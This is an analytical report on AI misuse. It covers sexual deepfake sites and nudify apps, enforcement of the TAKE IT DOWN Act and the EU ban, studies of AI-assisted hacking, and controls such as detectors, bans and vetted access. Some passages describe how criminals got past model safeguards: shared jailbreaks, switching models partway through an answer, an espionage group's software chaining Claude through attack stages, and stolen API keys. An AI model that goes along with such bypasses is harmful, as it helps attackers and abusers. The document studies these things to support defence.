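The number of attacks such an operation prevents is the size of the fall in attacks multiplied by how long it lasts. A fall of a third for ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as would normally happen in 3.3 weeks. A fall of 20–40% for six weeks prevents 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth. These gains are modest but real, because a game server that stays online during those weeks avoids harm even if attacks later return to their old level. Delay helps less with sexual deepfakes, because a picture posted six weeks late can circulate for just as long.

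More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back at new addresses, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second wave did, typically within two. The owners were clearly determined and had probably prepared for a seizure. But the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, so many customers evidently didn't follow a seller to a new address, even when the site looked almost the same.

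Some of those customers may have given up, and others must have found a different seller or been replaced by new customers, since the attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues also found signs in online discussions that repeated seizures made users feel less safe and led some sellers to leave the trade. These benefits come more slowly, so a count of attacks over a few weeks would miss them.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite similar results from earlier US legislation. In 2018 Congress passed two bills against sex trafficking, and two large sites for sex advertising shut down two weeks later. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of US law. Foreign hosting is also an obstacle for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Website A's records, for example, pointed to Belize.

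### Prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act took effect when Trump signed it in May 2025. Those provisions cover publishing a sexual deepfake, or threatening to, but not making one and keeping it private.

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was a man from Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. With so many alternatives, closing any one of them would have made almost no difference to him.

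Earlier arrests hadn't stopped him either. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, but he kept harassing his victims. Police charged him again in April, and more women reported him in June. In September 2026, the court sentenced him to 15 years. Prison will at least keep him away from his victims, but the sentence is little evidence of what the new offence adds, because the deepfake charge alone would have carried a far shorter term.

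Two men arrested in May 2026 face up to two years in prison, the Act's maximum for publishing deepfakes of adults. Prosecutors allege that both kept posting throughout the Act's first year. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* accuses one of publishing at least 360 albums of about 90 women, which drew millions of views, and the other of publishing about 113 albums of about 50 women. Neither has been convicted. If the allegations are right, making this a federal crime did not deter two prolific publishers, at least while nobody was enforcing the law.

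For most people who post sexual deepfakes, the chance of prosecution must still seem tiny. Almost 11,000 people contributed to Website A's deepfake section during the study. Even if all three American defendants had posted there, they would make up less than 0.03% of contributors. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts expect such cases to become harder to prosecute. Under the choice model, a well-publicised increase in prosecutions would probably deter more people than a longer maximum sentence.

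In June 2026 the authorities used the Act against a website for the first time, seizing two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes an investigation that began with a tip from Italian police and led to an arrest in Nice. An arrest makes it harder for a site to return the next day than losing a domain alone does, as the attack sellers showed. The announcement gives no information on where the visitors went.

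### The duty to remove images

Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to let people report intimate images published without their consent, and to remove those images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, explains that platforms must also remove identical copies they know about.

The 48-hour removal duty affects the reward for publishing an image more than the effort of making one. A student who posts a deepfake to humiliate a classmate gets less out of it if the picture is removed the next day. But the victim has to find the image first, and 48 hours is long enough for a whole school to see it. Posts on 4chan disappear within days anyway, so a request there may arrive too late to matter.

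Soon after the duty began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal, and they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. This part of the Act is limited, because a nudify site could meet the FTC's complaint by adding a removal form and still undress people in photographs for users who save the results to their own phones.

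In September, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that ignored them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). No FTC lawsuit under the Act seems to have been reported by early December. The agency could collect useful figures by asking the 15 large companies it wrote to in May how many removal requests they receive, how many they meet within 48 hours and how often the same image reappears.

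### Removing models and apps

Other measures are meant to take away the tools. Civitai is a website where people share image models, including versions trained to reproduce a specific person's face. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned content depicting real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

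This is one of the clearest cases of displacement in AI misuse, because the same files turned up in a new place. The displacement was probably far from complete. Ding and colleagues put the number of model versions made for nonconsensual sexual images in the tens of thousands, so the 5,000 that reappeared may be a small part of what Civitai had hosted. But anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, and a few determined people can re-upload files for thousands of casual users. Civitai also stayed open after losing its payment companies, by turning to cryptocurrency.

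Apps show a similar pattern. Apple removed several nudify apps in July 2026 after legal action (Pal, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, 2026). In October, Tech Transparency Project researchers set up test accounts for a 13-year-old boy and found 135 such apps available in the Apple and Google stores, although both companies prohibit them (*How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, 2026). Apps that the companies had since removed still worked on the test phones. So a removal can stop new users from finding an app without affecting people who already have it.

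Developers also disguise their products. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that look like ordinary tools and reveal a deepfake generator after installation. This looks like displacement of method by the sellers, who have to get past the stores' reviewers. But a casual user who searches for a nudify app is less likely to find one presented as a photo editor, unless they see an advertisement or hear about it from a friend.

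Researchers found 38 apps earlier in 2026, but the later totals of 135 and 400 came from different searches with different definitions, so the counts can't be used to show that the number of apps is growing. The Tech Transparency Project's 135 apps have 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue in total, which surely includes a great deal of ordinary photo and video editing. By contrast, in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) valued the nudify trade at no more than $36 million a year.

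### Banning the tools themselves

Some governments have gone further and banned the tools. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Elon Musk and nudify apps, thinks xAI has a good case because the law is written so broadly.

The European Union's ban came into force on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. That morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still available in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Most relied on a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which users can do without having it.

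For the same investigation, reporters uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the picture showed nobody real, the test doesn't prove that any site broke the law, but it does show that casual users face few obstacles. At least two sites said they sent photographs to Qwen, an open-weight model that its developer can't easily withdraw.

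The sites still depend on companies that can refuse to serve them, including Cloudflare and Google. MrDeepfakes closed after losing one such supplier. But the attack sellers found new addresses within days, so losing a supplier may close one site permanently and barely interrupt another.

One morning is far too early to judge the ban, but traffic from October provides a baseline. That month the sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide, of which 6.3 million, or about one in six, came from the EU. If the ban works, European visits should fall by spring while visits from elsewhere stay level. Researchers would have to follow new sites as well as these ten, or they would mistake a move to another address for a fall. They would also have to allow for Europeans hiding their location with a VPN, because that would make the ban look more effective than it was.

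## Is AI bringing planned offences within reach of casual offenders?

Most nudify sites can now turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude in one step, often for free. A few years ago, making the same image took specialist software and practice, which deterred casual offenders. When a tool removes the preparation an offence used to need, people who would once have given up can commit it, and small obstacles can then deter some of them.

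Suppose (with invented numbers, and ignoring penalties) that 1,000 people want a sexual deepfake enough to put in up to 100 units of effort. Another 100,000 have a passing wish for one, and the most effort they would put in ranges evenly from 0 to 20 units. If making the picture takes 50 units, only the first 1,000 people do it, and requiring ten more units stops none of them. If AI cuts the effort to 2 units, 91,000 people do it, and requiring ten more units stops 50,000 of them, or 55%.

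But AI might mainly make skilled offenders faster, in which case there would be few newcomers for friction to stop. The evidence is much clearer for sexual deepfakes than for hacking.

### From celebrities to classmates

Makers of early sexual deepfakes needed technical skill and many pictures of the target, so they mostly chose famous women. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which female entertainers were targeted in 99% of the abuse on deepfake pornography sites. By 2023 a beginner could make a basic fake in an evening. In a pilot for *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), three of four participants needed less than 90 minutes. That is unlikely to deter someone with a grudge, but it may be more time than someone would spend on a joke.

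Image generators then made it easier to produce a particular person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined 34,440 downloadable models of celebrities, many with sexual labels. Training such a model takes about 20 clear photographs. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the newest tools need only one, so anyone with a profile picture can become a target.

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. They used software to discard non-sexual pictures, look for signs of AI generation or digitally removed clothing, and classify each target as a celebrity or non-celebrity. Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform counted as a celebrity. The filtering left 24,105 items, including 8,203 videos. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies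 of other sites.

The evidence for that change is weaker than the comparison suggests. MrDeepfakes, the subject of much of the earlier research, allowed only celebrity targets, so its low figure for other targets partly reflects that rule. The comparison also mixes what makers choose to publish on such sites with what users ask for on a request board. Acquaintances were already common targets in the earlier 4chan requests that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled. Counting targets on the same board in the same way every year would be a much better test.

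Errors by the software are a smaller worry. It classified 88 of 100 test images correctly, and even if every error had mislabelled a celebrity as a non-celebrity, the true share of non-celebrities would still be about 44%.

So the size of the shift is unknown, but other evidence suggests that people without technical skill now commit this abuse. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using nudify tools on classmates since 2023. Few of those students would probably have learned to run face-swapping software to do this.

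### A few makers and many requesters

A casual user doesn't need a tool if someone else will make the picture. On the 4chan board, a requester posts a photograph and says what they want, and a maker may reply with the result. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for pictures of non-celebrities. They could match only 22.6% of the requests to a reply, though their face-matching software probably missed some matches.

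Sixty-one makers who used a name and had each posted at least five items accounted for 20.7% of all the items, and the busiest posted 780. It is unclear how many people made the rest, because 91% of posts on the board were anonymous. A handful of other prolific makers could have produced most of it, or thousands of people could have posted one picture each.

One deepfake can therefore combine opportunistic and planned misuse. The requester needs a photograph and a one-sentence request. The maker may have bought a powerful graphics card, installed several models and advertised a paid service on Discord or Telegram. Both are responsible for the harm, but the same control won't work equally well on both.

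Refusals and payment pages on commercial services can stop a requester, who may then turn to the board. But most requests there seem to go unanswered, and more requesters don't mean more makers, so probably only some of the people turned away would get what they wanted. Refusals have little effect on makers, who can run open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Wan at home. Models from the Stable Diffusion family produced 42.4% of the fully synthetic images, and Wan produced 66.5% of the videos.

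Stopping makers therefore depends more on finding them, closing their threads and cutting off their paid services. Stopping them might also reduce demand, because requests peaked when the busiest maker opened new threads. If all 61 named makers stopped and nobody replaced them, about a fifth of the items would disappear.

Somebody would probably replace some of them, however. Of the 61 makers, 17 also gave technical advice. In a separate study of 282,154 comments from another 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues linked 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a maker to people who teach others. This suggests that people can move from casual requests to planned misuse, and that moderators should remove tutorials as well as pictures. It doesn't prove that the teachers caused the change, since someone who has already decided to make deepfakes will look for a teacher.

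### A riskier group of hackers

Researchers disagree about whether AI has made hacking accessible to casual offenders in the same way. A serious break-in has several stages, each of which has traditionally required some expertise. The attacker has to get into a network, find valid accounts, move between machines and take data out without setting off an alarm.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the user (including technical skill), Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

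Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. But use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also report that more people with low or middling skill were using Claude in live attacks, but don't say how many.

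Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that AI can now do work inside a network for people who don't know how to do it themselves. As evidence, it reports that the least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The gap is small, but nobody knows how many techniques the least skilled would have managed without Claude, or how well they used them.

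The rise in risk scores is also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic had become about 2.5 times better at finding riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, their share would have risen from 33.5% to 56.1% without any change in the people misusing Claude. Claude also improved during the year, so the same request from the same person could have received more help and a higher score. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours heavy users over people who tried something once.

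The score also measures how worrying an account looks, and was not meant to predict whether an attack would succeed. A beginner who asks Claude for help at every stage of a break-in might score highly and still fail at the first obstacle.

### What hackers tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied cybercrime forums and reached a much less alarming conclusion in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts and selected 97,895 threads that matched AI-related keywords and began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the period to 10 July 2026, which raised the number of selected threads to 175,290.

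AI mostly helped people who could already program. They used chatbots for tasks they had previously done with search engines and cheat sheets, such as explaining an error or writing routine code. Several of them warned that a user has to know enough to notice when the code is wrong. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new software flaw.

Beginners often preferred ready-made scripts, which already circulated cheaply or for free. This may best explain the difference between hacking and sexual deepfakes. Someone with no skill could rent a denial-of-service attack long before chatbots could write code, so there was less of a barrier for AI to remove in common cybercrimes.

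Chatbots made for criminals, such as WormGPT, attracted a lot of excitement but few reports of success. The apparent developers of one admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. AI most clearly helped schemes that already relied on automation, including spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

Claude became widely used on the forums from January 2026, but mainly for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then found they couldn't make money from it.

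### Can both studies be right?

The two studies recorded different things about different people.

| | Guru and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 832 banned Claude accounts | 97,895 forum threads, later 175,290 |
| Period | March 2025 to March 2026 | November 2022 to July 2026 |
| What it records | What people used Claude for | What people said about AI |
| Who is missing | Users of other models, and anyone Anthropic didn't catch | Closed groups, and people who don't post |

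Suppose 20,000 beginners try to hack with AI in a year and 1% of them get inside a network. On a forum, the 19,800 who failed would far outnumber the 200 who succeeded. If those 200 appeared among 832 banned accounts, they would make up almost a quarter of the sample. A researcher studying the forum would report that AI is useless to beginners, while one studying the banned accounts would report that beginners are becoming dangerous, and both would be describing their data accurately.

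People also have reasons to keep quiet. A beginner who gets everything from Claude doesn't need to ask a forum, and one who has found a profitable method may not want competitors. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI worked well for beginners, someone would be selling guides and tools to others, as happened with earlier kinds of cybercrime. They found very little of this, which is fairly persuasive evidence about the open forums but weaker evidence about private groups on Telegram or Discord.

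The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The highest-scoring account in Anthropic's sample belonged to a state-sponsored espionage group. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users, but stood out because it had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human help. Building that software takes skill, which fits the forum finding that skilled people gain most. The lone activist in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report wasn't necessarily a beginner either.

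The sources conflict on whether AI has lowered the skill needed for a serious break-in. Anthropic's conclusion goes further than its evidence. The company could strengthen that evidence by publishing, for each six-month period, how many low-skilled users attempted to work inside a network and how many succeeded. Until then, the evidence that AI has made capable hackers faster is stronger than the evidence that it has turned many casual offenders into intruders.

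That could change quickly if someone packages and sells software like the espionage group's, because buyers won't need the skill to build it. Hughes and colleagues had found no market for such software by July 2026, but their data end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported from September.

### The jump after ChatGPT

Crime reports might avoid the selection problem in data from forum posts and account bans. In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (also known as *Unintentional Consequences*), Luu and Samuel (2025) compared reports from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks and other abuse, and Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

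Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the weekly reports before the release and another to those after it:

Y = β₀ + β₁·T + β₂·A + β₃·S + ε

Y is the number of reports in a week, and T is the number of weeks since the data began. A is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, and S is the number of weeks since the release. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the remaining variation.

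Weekly reports of internet addresses jumped by 1.12 million (95% confidence interval 625,000 to 1.61 million), to about 24% above the level that the old trend predicted. Weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by 722, to about 76% above the predicted level.

The first jump may have been short-lived. Luu and Samuel estimated β₃ at −16,670 reports a week and called this decline trivial beside the jump, but it accumulates. By the end of the data, about 47 weeks after the release, it would have removed roughly 783,000 of the extra 1.12 million reports. The estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no decline, but it is also compatible with the jump having mostly faded within a year.

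A more serious problem is that only the date connects either jump to ChatGPT. Anything else that changed in late November 2022 could produce the same result. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy 19 days before ChatGPT's release, which could have given scammers a new story to tell or made victims more likely to report them. Luu and Samuel still found a jump of about 700 scam reports a week after adjusting for the price of Bitcoin, but that adjustment can't account for every effect of an exchange's collapse.

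The number of reports can also rise without any increase in crime. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new participants could produce what looks like a surge in crime. The speed of the change is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused it. Criminals would have had to adopt ChatGPT almost immediately, but Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of WormGPT and of ways round chatbots' safeguards grew only some months later. It is also unclear how a chatbot that writes text could so quickly add more than a million internet addresses a week to the reports.

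Luu and Samuel could have tested some of this by pretending that ChatGPT came out in other weeks and checking how often a similar jump appeared. They could also have compared these reports with reports of a crime that ChatGPT was unlikely to help with. Without such a comparison, the design shows that reports rose around the time of the release but doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT caused the rise. Luu and Samuel also advise caution about causality.

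Even sound evidence that AI caused a rise in reported offences would not show whether casual offenders were responsible. A skilled gang sending ten times as many scam messages could produce the same number of reports as a thousand beginners sending their first.

### Giving novices the task

A randomised trial can directly test what AI adds to a beginner's abilities. Researchers have run such trials in biology, where they worry that AI could help someone make a weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of these trials (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In a study of 57 novices who worked only on computers, AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate. But in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory, AI made no significant difference to the main outcome and helped only modestly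 with intermediate steps.

The trials used different tasks and models, so the contrast has more than one possible explanation. Still, it is a good reason not to infer too much from what a beginner can get a chatbot to write, since someone may receive correct instructions and be unable to carry them out. That limitation matters less in hacking, where an AI agent can run the commands itself, and hardly at all for a deepfake, where the output is the finished product.

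A hacking trial could randomly assign volunteers without security training ready-made scripts, an AI agent, or both, and ask them to break into a practice network. If the scripts alone worked as well as the agent, that would support Hughes and colleagues. If volunteers with the agent got much further into the network, that would support Anthropic's conclusion.

### Putting some of the difficulty back

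If AI reduces the preparation an offence requires, a model's safeguards can restore some of it. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users shared successful jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) in the early days of ChatGPT. After late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many turned to running open-weight models on their own computers, but these models were generally slower and less useful. By 2026 some jailbreaks involved connecting several tools and switching between models partway through an answer, which a beginner would have to learn before using them for an offence.

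Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse difficult enough to hold it back on a large scale, even though they can't deter motivated attackers. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because people whose jailbreaks work have less reason to complain, and the study had no comparison group using an unprotected model.

Hughes and colleagues suggest using the price of sexual deepfakes to measure how well safeguards work, since nobody would pay much for pictures that anyone could make easily. In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a single nude image. Cui and colleagues cite more recent services that charge as little as $0.06, and Grok produced millions of sexualised images at no charge to most users. The first two prices come from different kinds of seller, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly the images became easier to make. But researchers could record the lowest price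 among working services each month, including the many free ones, and see whether it rises in Europe now that the EU has banned the tools.

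## Which controls suit which group?

A company usually has to choose its controls before it knows whether it is dealing with a casual misuser or a determined actor. The table gives the probable effect of ten controls on each group. "Safe defaults" are limits a developer builds into a product for every user, such as preventing an image editor from undressing people in photographs. "Shared intelligence" means companies tell each other about groups they have caught.

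| Control | Casual misusers | Determined actors | Evidence | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Large effect: many won't look for another tool | Small: they switch tools | Moderate: abuse on Grok's public account fell, but several things changed at once | Low if the blocked feature has few good uses |
| Refusals | Many probably give up | Small: they reword, split the task or go elsewhere | Weak for casual misusers; many case studies of determined actors | Moderate: models also refuse some novelists and security testers |
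| Friction | Large effect | Small, unless it makes every new account expensive | Moderate: Grok's payment limit and ordinary crime | Moderate: everyone pays, and poorer users feel it most |
| Warnings | Some stop | Little effect, and some may hide better | Strong on decoy websites; none on AI services | Very low |
| Account bans | Many probably don't return | Many return while accounts are cheap | Moderate on Wikipedia; weak on AI services | High for anyone the company bans by mistake |
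| Identity checks | Probably large: users become traceable | Moderate: they need false documents or stolen accounts | Weak: mostly inference | High: less privacy, and some people lack the right documents |
| Limited access to dangerous capabilities | Small: few casual misusers need them | Delays them by some months | Weak: a few case studies | Moderate: defenders have to apply and wait |
| Shared intelligence | Very little | Helps companies find groups that return | Weak: the companies' own case studies | Low, but one company's mistake can spread to others |
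| Police referral | Rarely suitable | Can protect a threatened person; little use against foreign officials | Weak: a few cases | High for anyone the company reports by mistake |
| Prosecution | Depends on how likely they think it is | Removes those whom police catch; little effect abroad | Strong for ordinary crime; weak for AI misuse | Low |

These ratings are judgements, because nobody has tested the ten controls against each other on one AI service. The controls that work best on casual misusers mostly apply to everyone, so the company doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions. Controls that target individuals work best on determined actors, but they depend on the company identifying the right people.

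Some controls also strengthen each other. Requiring payment makes each ban cost a scam network more money, and if a forged passport passes an identity check, investigators may later use it to connect ten accounts that share it.

### A million false alarms

When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 0.1% of a service's 100 million users misuse it, and a detector catches 95% of the misusers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

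| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Everyone else | 99,900,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 1,094,000 |

Only 95,000 of the 1,094,000 flagged users, or about 9%, are misusers. The detector is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a user is a misuser from 0.1% to 9%. But if the company banned everyone it flagged, it would ban more than ten innocent people for every misuser.

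Whether a response is worthwhile depends on what it does to both kinds of people. Let p be the chance that a flagged user is a misuser, V the harm that the response prevents if so, and H the harm it does if the user is innocent. The response does more good than harm if

p·V > (1 − p)·H, or V/H > (1 − p)/p

With p at 8.7%, the right-hand side is about 10.5, so the response must prevent at least 10.5 times as much harm per misuser as it causes per innocent user. A warning easily meets this threshold because it delays an innocent user by only a few seconds. A ban may not meet it, because an innocent user could lose years of saved work, and banning a teenager who would have lost interest after one picture prevents very little harm.

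Warning people first also provides information. Suppose that 90% of the misusers the company caught are casual, and that 80% of those don't try again after a warning. The determined actors all carry on. What a second flag then reveals depends on why the detector makes mistakes:

| | Innocent users | Casual misusers | Determined actors | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 999,000 | 85,500 | 9,500 | 9% |
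| Second flag, if mistakes are random | 9,990 | 16,245 | 9,025 | 72% |
| Second flag, if 30% of mistakes recur | 299,700 | 16,245 | 9,025 | 8% |

The detector's mistakes probably aren't random, because a crime novelist whose manuscript triggered it last week will trigger it again with the next chapter. If 30% of wrongly flagged users are flagged again, a second flag is slightly less reliable than the first, since most casual misusers will have stopped by then. If mistakes were random, a second flag would be fairly good grounds for a suspension.

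The company therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as a stolen payment card, a link to a banned account or a person's reading of the conversation, before it does anything severe. Suppose human reviewers check all 1,094,000 flagged accounts, confirm 80% of the misusers and clear 95% of the innocent users. About 60% of the accounts still flagged would belong to misusers. At five minutes per account, the review would take about 50 people working full time for a year, which a company with 100 million users could afford. Almost 50,000 innocent people would still face a ban, so they would need a way to appeal.

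Some evidence is strong enough to justify a severe response immediately. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. For 12,614 of them, software matched a file to the digital fingerprint of known child abuse material, and such matches are rarely wrong. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new material, which is harder and more likely to produce errors.

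### Why grave threats are different

If a user describes a plan to kill someone, the attack could happen before a second flag is raised. A warning might also lead the user to stop talking to the chatbot but carry on with the plan.

However, people planning a killing are so rare that false alarms become an even bigger problem. Suppose there are 100 of them among the 100 million users. A second detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, a hundredth of the first detector's rate. It still flags about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

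If the company passed all of these to the police, officers would probably miss the real threats among them. If reviewers first cleared 98% of the harmless people and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, the police would receive about 286 reports, 86 of them real. Even if police visits prevented only one killing in ten, they would save one life for roughly every 23 visits to harmless people. Most people would probably accept that, though a police visit can be frightening and sometimes dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

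So a grave threat can justify skipping the warning, but not the human review, which has to happen within hours.

### Graduated penalties

Graduated penalties start mild and become more severe as the misuse continues, the evidence improves or the possible harm grows. Someone who asks an image editor to undress a classmate might first get a refusal and an explanation. After a second attempt they could lose the editing feature for a week, and after a third a reviewer would decide whether to close the account.

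Google described a simple version of this in November 2026, after a developer's post about losing his whole Google account reached millions of people. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports Google's explanation that its systems for detecting hijacked accounts had made a mistake unrelated to his use of AI. Google said it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, its coding app, and then disables only that service, so they keep their email, photographs and everything else in the account.

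This approach makes mistakes less harmful and leaves the user with something to lose. A user who loses everything after one bad request has no further penalty to fear from that company.

The developers' reaction shows another drawback of severe penalties. Some said they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts, and others suggested opening a throwaway account to try it. If honest users open throwaway accounts because they fear a mistaken ban, more users will have accounts they don't mind losing, and bans will deter people less.

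Other companies are less gradual. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it decides that someone has committed a bannable offence, and says it has zero tolerance for using its tools to assist violence. Anthropic lists warnings, suspension and termination as possible responses but doesn't commit to using them in a particular order.

A scam network can use warnings to learn which requests attract attention without being penalised. A company can avoid most of this by basing the penalty on the evidence as well as the number of offences. For example, it can skip the warning for an account that shares a payment card with a banned network.

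### Identity checks and vetted access

An identity check establishes who a user is. For vetted access, the company also considers what the user does and why they need a capability that it withholds from most users.

Anderljung and Hazell argued in 2023 that restricting a capability is most justified when misuse could do very great harm, other measures don't work well enough alone, and the developer can target the restriction. Otherwise, they prefer measures further along the Misuse Chain. The ability to find software flaws meets their conditions fairly well. An attacker can do great damage with one unknown flaw, bans don't stop someone who steals a customer's key, and most users never need the capability.

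OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) explains the company's principle, which is that defenders should have broad access to advanced hacking capabilities, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By late November 2026, OpenAI had three levels of access in a programme called Daybreak:

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
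|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Ordinary security work, such as reviewing and fixing code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to a specialised hacking model |

The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval on top of Daybreak Red. Approved users still face some refusals. They also have to switch Daybreak on before a request, so ordinary work keeps the normal safeguards.

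An individual who wants Daybreak Blue has to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device the user must have to sign in. A thief who steals the password can't sign in without the key.

Stolen API keys gave the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates weeks of free access to Claude. OpenAI also guards against this by having GPT-6 Cyber accept API requests only from internet addresses it has approved, so a stolen key wouldn't work from the thief's own computer. The thief would have to operate from inside the victim's network, which is harder to do and easier to notice.

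Anthropic blocks requests with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. It also restricts some work that both attackers and defenders do, such as looking for new flaws. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to do this restricted work on selected models.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly. It gave access to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and then to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations can use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. The restriction prevents ordinary customers from misusing the model, but a determined criminal may still try to steal access, as with the attempts on Anthropic's unreleased model.

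Google also checks some users' identities. The developer in Sharma's article said that Antigravity blocked him from using its models until he proved his identity, and that he lost the account while trying to prove it. It is unclear whether Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has a programme that gives vetted users access to hacking capabilities.

### Whom do the checks shut out?

Identity checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for the Red level, so an independent researcher may have weaker tools than a large company's security team. Someone who can't afford a subscription and a security key, or who has no suitable identity document, can't get the Blue level either.

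These people lose only the restricted capabilities, since anyone who fails OpenAI's check can still use ChatGPT with its ordinary safeguards. This is a good reason to reserve identity checks for dangerous capabilities rather than require them of every user. It doesn't help the researcher, though, and some of the people who find serious flaws work alone.

Security researchers also complain that attackers can avoid vetting by using an open-weight model or a stolen key, while defenders who follow the rules wait for approval or are refused. Vetted access is meant to solve this by giving defenders better tools than attackers can easily obtain. Whether it does depends on how quickly and fairly companies approve applicants. Companies could show this by publishing how long applicants wait, how many they reject and how many approved users later misuse their access.

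Due process is also a concern, because OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also admits that it removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of its own technical error, and that they then had to reapply with no guarantee of success. A researcher investigating an attack could lose their tools through no fault of their own.

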